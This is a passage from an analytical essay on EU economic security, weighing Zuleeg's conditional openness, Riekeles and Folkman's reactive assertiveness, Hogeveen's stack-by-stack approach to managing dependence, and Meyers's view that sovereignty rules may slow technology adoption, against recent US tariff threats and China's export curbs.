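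In November 2026, the United States proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under Section 301, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The proposal came from separate investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, so it is not evidence that Washington was punishing the EU for the Google fine. The US and EU had already agreed on the 15% rate at Turnberry. The US Supreme Court had since struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and his administration may simply have been looking for a new legal basis for that rate.

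Two recent cases against Meta offer conflicting evidence on whether the EU needs harsher remedies. In late November, Meta avoided a DSA fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report. The EU's technology commissioner, quoted in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026), said users had sometimes needed up to 20 clicks. The threat of an ordinary fine seems to have been enough in this case. On 3 December, however, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. If the preliminary finding stands, it supports the complaint that a large platform can follow the DSA's procedures for years without fixing the problem.

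### Turnberry and Greenland as tests

American threats did not ease after the EU's concessions at Turnberry. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that in June 2026, a day after the EU ratified the deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American companies. Von Thun and colleagues proposed such a tax as one way to pay for enforcement.

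Concessions did not stop the threats, but because threats also followed acts of enforcement, within a day in Google's case, the record does not show that concessions caused more of them. Nor does it disprove Costa's claim that the deal had avoided a dangerous escalation, since no one can know whether a trade war would have happened without it.

In their essay for the European Policy Centre's review, Riekeles and Folkman argue for a doctrine of "reactive assertiveness", and they think a dispute over Greenland shows it working. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire the island, a self-governing territory of Denmark. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and Trump dropped the threat within days. They write that European signals regained credibility only once Washington seriously believed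 the EU might use the instrument.

They offer no evidence of what American officials believed, and Trump had other reasons to retreat. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and some Republicans in Congress opposed the idea. Trump announced the change after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and said they had the framework of a deal on Greenland, which let him call the retreat a success. The EU also had tariffs on €93 billion of American goods ready from the previous year's dispute. Even if fear of European retaliation decided the matter, it may have been fear of those tariffs. The threat of the Anti-Coercion Instrument may have helped, but the episode cannot show how much.

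Better evidence that retaliation can work against Trump comes from China. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official whom Folkman interviewed for the same review, said that after the American tariffs of April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earth minerals, some American factories shut down, the stock market fell and Washington eased off. Market panic also played a part, but unlike the EU, which had only discussed retaliation, China had carried it out.

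Any credibility the EU gained over Greenland did not protect its technology laws from Trump's later threats, in June and July 2026. European governments unite more easily to defend a member state's territory than to defend a fine on Google. When von Thun and colleagues wrote their paper, they could name only two governments that had spoken up for the EU's digital rules, those of France and Spain. Two countries fall far short of the qualified majority that the Anti-Coercion Instrument requires.

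## Economic security between the United States and China

In 2025 the EU came under economic pressure from Trump's tariffs and China's restrictions on exports of critical minerals. Fabian Zuleeg, the EPC's chief executive, had argued since 2023 that the EU should prepare for governments that use trade as a weapon. He wants Europe to stay open to foreign trade and investment, but with conditions.

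### From de-risking to conditional openness

In *Economic security*, Zuleeg (2023) started from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had shown the danger of depending on Russian gas. He called for de-risking where possible and decoupling where necessary. De-risking means finding the imports that a hostile government could cut off and arranging other supplies, while decoupling means ending the trade. Zuleeg thought Europe could give up Russian energy without much lasting damage, but that breaking with a systemically important economy, most obviously China, would probably lower living standards.

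He accepted that security has "an efficiency price worth paying". He also wanted the EU to do more of the spending, because separate national subsidies were splitting the single market. The paper warns that "prioritising everything will deliver nothing", but it does not rank its ten recommendations, which range from defence to the economic stability of neighbouring countries.

Edward Fishman, a former American official interviewed in the European Policy Centre's *Brussels Economic Security Review*, argues that countries can have any two of economic security, economic interdependence and geopolitical rivalry, but not all three. The West and the Soviet Union were rivals that traded little. In the 1990s governments traded freely because they no longer saw each other as rivals. Rivalry has since returned while the trade has continued, so governments feel insecure, and Fishman expects them to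 give up some of the trade.

Zuleeg would like Europe to give up as little openness as possible. In his essay for the review, he defines conditional openness as "openness shaped by risk, resilience, reciprocity and the behaviour of others". A country that closes its own market, or has used exports as a threat, would get less access to the European market.

These conditions now apply to the United States too. The 2023 paper treated it mainly as a partner in sanctions on Russia, though it also asked the EU to plan for the end of the transatlantic alliance. Zuleeg's *The economics of economic security* (December 2025) lists Trump's "coercive trade tactics" alongside Russia's use of energy and China's control of raw materials.

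The essay does not say how much risk should trigger which restriction. Zuleeg, in *Towards a European economic security model*, comes closest to a mechanism by proposing a "security override" that would let the EU suspend openness in exceptional circumstances, so that 27 governments do not each do it separately. Someone would still have to decide when to use it. An invasion crosses a visible line, as Zuleeg (2026) points out in *Economic security dilemmas differ from traditional security threats*, but a government that subsidises an industry purely for growth at home can still leave other countries dependent on it.

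### Free riders and like-minded countries

Suppose one European carmaker pays extra for a second source of magnets, while a competitor buys only from China and sells its cars for less. If China never restricts exports, the first company loses customers and gets no benefit from the extra spending. Zuleeg (2026), in *The hidden cost of security leakage*, calls this "security leakage", by analogy with carbon leakage, in which factories move abroad to escape carbon costs. If most companies choose the cheap supplier, the whole industry becomes easy to coerce.

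Governments can free ride in the same way, by enjoying protection other countries pay for. Zuleeg therefore wants the EU to jointly fund whatever protects everyone. Where only participants benefit, he wants explicit rules on who may join and what they pay.

Who should be let in depends on what "like-minded" means, and diplomats use the term loosely. In *What does “like-mindedness” really mean?*, Zuleeg (2026) distinguishes countries that are functionally like-minded, because their interests align on one issue, from those that are like-minded in values, because they share principles such as liberal democracy and the rule of law. The EU might work with China on climate change and still not want a Chinese company to run its hospitals' databases. He argues that only shared values create enough trust for countries to accept being vulnerable to each other.

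He wants countries that pass the stricter test to form an Economic Security Alliance. Members would share risks, coordinate their trade measures, respond together to coercion and accept some dependence on one another. Each would have to make firm commitments and pay its share. The alliance is still an idea. The forum site behind the European Policy Centre's *Europe's make-or-break moment* describes the centre's work as exploring "the scope for" one.

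The main difficulty with Zuleeg's alliance is deciding who belongs. He asks where the United States now stands, and whether EU governments that undermine democratic norms still count as like-minded. *Relearning the Language of Power* (Barth and Eisl, 2026), a report for the Geostrategic Europe Taskforce, a group of 14 policy experts, suggests broader coalitions with countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil, partly because of what they export. A broader coalition could threaten to withhold more goods than Zuleeg's alliance, but it would be less reliable because its members would have less reason to accept losses for each other.

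### Two ways to choose the wrong supplier

Zuleeg's conditions can fail in two ways. The EU can ignore a real danger, or it can act on an exaggerated one and pay for protection it did not need. (He calls these type I and type II errors, which reverses the usual statistical labels.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employment office from the earlier example has to renew its cloud contract. A European provider would cost €4 million a year more than the American one. If Washington ordered the American provider to stop serving it, the office would lose €60 million through emergency work and late payments. The office makes the first error if it stays and is then cut off, and the second if it moves and spends the extra €4 million a year when no order ever comes.

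Moving is worth it if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 4/60, or about 7%. But nobody knows that chance, because it depends on the intentions of politicians, who can hide them or change their minds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

Suppose the office could keep the American service and pay €1 million a year for a tested European backup, which would reduce the loss from a cut-off to €10 million. This would be the cheapest of the three options for any cut-off probability between 2% and 30%, so the office would need only a rough estimate of the risk to choose well. This is a good argument for the supplier diversification and contingency plans that Zuleeg recommends.

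The office's own accounts still understate the danger. If hundreds of public bodies lose access to the same cloud on the same day, they will compete for the same engineers and spare capacity. Each will tend to buy too little protection, which is why Zuleeg thinks governments have to step in.

### Reactive assertiveness

In their essay for the review, Riekeles and Folkman worry more that time is running out. They describe a "China shock" caused by overcapacity, meaning factories that can make far more than Chinese customers will buy. The surplus is sold abroad at prices European companies struggle to match. They say it threatens between 400 and 800 customs categories of goods, including steel, solar panels, electric cars, batteries, chemicals and machinery. That range is a rough guide at best, because they attribute it to unnamed "European assessments" and its upper figure is twice the lower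 one.

Analysts at the European Policy Centre think Beijing now regards overcapacity in strategic sectors as an asset. China's latest five-year plan aims for self-reliance in semiconductors, AI, aerospace and quantum technology. They say Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones first in China, then in other export markets and finally in Europe. But they point to China's slow growth, weak consumer demand and reliance on exports, which make access to the European market valuable to Beijing.

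Riekeles and Folkman use an argument from the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain why the EU's market has not deterred anyone. Jervis argued that a threat's effect depends on how much the other side expects to lose and how likely it thinks the threat is to be carried out. If Beijing thinks there is a 5% chance that the EU will impose a €20 billion penalty, it will treat the threat as a €1 billion problem. The EU can make the penalty larger, but Riekeles and Folkman think the main weakness is the low probability, because European leaders have so often avoided measures that would also hurt Europe.

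Their doctrine of "reactive assertiveness" is meant to raise that probability. The EU would announce red lines, prepare its responses in advance, and react automatically and proportionately when someone crossed one. They ask what Europe's red lines towards China should be but don't propose any.

They also want a European version of Section 301, the American trade law that Trump has turned against the EU's digital rules. European trade investigations usually go product by product and can take years. The new law would let the EU investigate a whole pattern of behaviour quickly and retaliate, if necessary by restricting access to the single market. Under one design in the essay, a political judgement that another country is acting unfairly would be enough to trigger measures. Under the other, measures would start automatically once overcapacity or the loss of European production passed a set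 threshold.

The automatic design fits the doctrine better. Zuleeg worries that governments can always decide not to use economic deterrents that also hurt them, and a political version of Section 301 would leave them that choice. But an automatic design is rigid, and might trigger measures during a crisis in which the EU badly needed Chinese cooperation. Calcara and Doppen (2026), in a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, describe a trade-off between rules that companies can predict and the freedom to respond quickly to new risks.

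Deterrence also works better against coercion than against overcapacity. A government that threatens tariffs over a digital law wants something and can withdraw the threat. China's surplus comes from how its economy works, and Riekeles and Folkman accept that Europe cannot realistically reshape China. Their Section 301 would mostly be ordinary protection for European industry if it were used against overcapacity. That may be justified, but the case for it depends on how much it costs European buyers and how many factories it saves, and Riekeles and Folkman estimate neither.

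### What Europe could withhold

Riekeles and Folkman cite 41 "critical chokepoints" where China depends on the EU, and 67 where the United States does, as evidence that Europe has the means to retaliate. A chokepoint is a part of the world economy that one country dominates and for which there are few substitutes. Both counts come from the Geostrategic Europe Taskforce report. Barth and Eisl used 2021–2023 trade data to count the products for which China or the United States bought more than 80% of its imports from the EU. The products they name include looms, paper machinery, large steam turbines, insulin and chemicals for making medicines. Including Japan's exports would add 37 products that could be used against China and 17 that could be used against the United States.

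An import share shows where a country buys a product now, not whether it could buy it elsewhere. Barth and Eisl say these goods are hard to replace quickly, but the trade data cannot establish that, and they omit domestic production. The kind of product also matters. A Chinese paper mill that cannot buy a new European machine can keep running its old ones for years, whereas a factory without rare earth magnets may have to stop within weeks. Diabetic patients need insulin urgently, but few European governments would withhold it from them to win a trade dispute, and Beijing knows that. The 41 products therefore give Europe less leverage than China gets from its roughly 90% share of rare earth processing.

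ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gives Europe a much stronger position because it dominates its market. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Relearning the language of power*, a Spanish commentary on the taskforce report, observes that such chokepoints are controlled by member states rather than the EU. The Netherlands itself decided to restrict exports of advanced machines to China, under strong American pressure. Europe's best source of leverage has therefore already been used to support US policy, and the EU cannot threaten to cut China off from machines that the Dutch already refuse to sell it.

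Elcano includes ASML's most advanced machines among the 41 and 67 products. Barth and Eisl mention ASML as the best-known example of European leverage, but do not name its machines among the products they counted.

The Netherlands was also at the centre of the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia in 2025, China retaliated by limiting exports of chips that carmakers needed. Zuleeg warns that protective measures can provoke retaliation. China could respond this way only because part of the supply ran through its territory, where the Dutch government could not enforce its control over the company.

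### Governing dependence layer by layer

Bart Hogeveen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), an outside contributor to the review, argues that only the United States and China have domestic technology industries large enough to pursue autonomy seriously, and that everyone else should learn to manage dependence.

Hogeveen analyses a digital service as a "stack", the layers of technology that make it up. A government website might run on an American cloud, in a data centre in the Gulf, on chips designed in Britain and made in Taiwan, with some software that volunteers maintain in China. Replacing one supplier changes only one of these layers. For each layer, Hogeveen would ask who owns it, who controls it and who can influence it, and above all whether a hostile government could interfere without anyone being able to stop or even detect it.

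Hogeveen thinks that democracies were right to exclude Chinese companies from 5G, but that the ban worked under unusual conditions. Governments could identify the risky layer, enforce the boundary and buy from other suppliers, such as Nokia or Ericsson. Few other technologies meet all three conditions. He would therefore keep tight control and domestic alternatives for identity systems, military command networks and critical utilities, and allow foreign suppliers elsewhere if there is good oversight and a fallback.

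This is more practical than asking whether a product is European. It would show the employment office whether its "European" backup rents servers from the same American company. But it would not remove the dependence. If both clouds need the same American software, the office can only write a better contingency plan until someone builds a substitute. Hogeveen also advises investing in alternatives.

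He also tells readers to watch China most closely. By his own test, Europe should pay similar attention to American suppliers, since American law can apply to data held on European servers and Washington has already cut foreign users off from some AI models.

As an example, Hogeveen writes that Iranian drones hit "Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)" data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. AWS stands for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. He cites no news report for the strikes, and the two ASPI publications behind the essay date from November 2025, too early to document them. He also gives no source for his claim that the most widely distributed systems held up best. The example therefore adds little to the good reasons engineers already have for spreading a service over several sites.

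### Whether security can pay for itself

Zuleeg also makes the more ambitious claim that economic security, done properly, can make Europe more competitive. He reasons that customers in a dangerous world will value reliable suppliers, so resilience "can command a premium". He also expects joint European action to avoid duplicated spending. He gives no figures for either effect.

The premium is hard to reconcile with Zuleeg's account of security leakage, because careful companies would not lose business to careless ones if customers willingly paid more for a secure supplier. His solution is for governments to include security in the rules for public contracts and funding, so that careful companies earn more. This could help those companies, but taxpayers would pay the premium, and a higher bill for the same service does not raise productivity.

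Zach Meyers, research director at CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, sees the trade-off differently in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025). He argues that Europe's growth problem is mainly that it uses too little technology. Since the EU leads in few of the technologies that matter most, companies will have to adopt foreign ones to become more productive. Rules that favour European suppliers could make them adopt less technology overall. He gives the example of Gaia-X, the cloud project that Aktoudianakis supported in 2020, which in his view concentrated on reducing dependence and neglected to build a sustainable business.

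Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which sell the foreign technology in question, were among the CERRE members that supported the paper. Its comparison of cost and funding does not depend on their interests, though. Advocates of a complete European set of digital technologies put its cost at €300 billion, while the Commission's proposed competitiveness fund would allocate about €55 billion to digital leadership.

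Meyers considers an American "kill switch" for cloud services unlikely, but so damaging that a growth strategy has to allow for it. He supports European alternatives in a few sensitive areas, rules requiring foreign suppliers to provide fallback options, and investment in new technologies where other countries might come to depend on Europe. Zuleeg could accept all of this, but the two disagree about how security affects growth before any European technology leads its market.

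The Centre for European Reform asked whether the Tech Sovereignty Package should make Europe richer or safer, and the same question is useful here. The employment office's backup makes Europe safer and slightly poorer, but it is still a sensible purchase. A European lead in a new kind of chip might make Europe both richer and safer. Calling both measures "competitiveness" makes it hard to tell later whether either one worked.

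Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between Zuleeg and Meyers. The first is whether private companies voluntarily pay more for otherwise similar services from secure suppliers. The second is how the EU's cloud proposal affects AI adoption if it becomes law. If public bodies under the strictest sovereignty requirements adopt AI more slowly than similar bodies outside them, Meyers is right that the requirements slow adoption. The third is how companies fared in real disruptions. Researchers could compare carmakers that had a second source of chips before the Nexperia dispute with those that did not, and weigh the value of the production saved against what the second source had cost in earlier years. If the production saved was worth more, Zuleeg would have the first solid evidence for his view.
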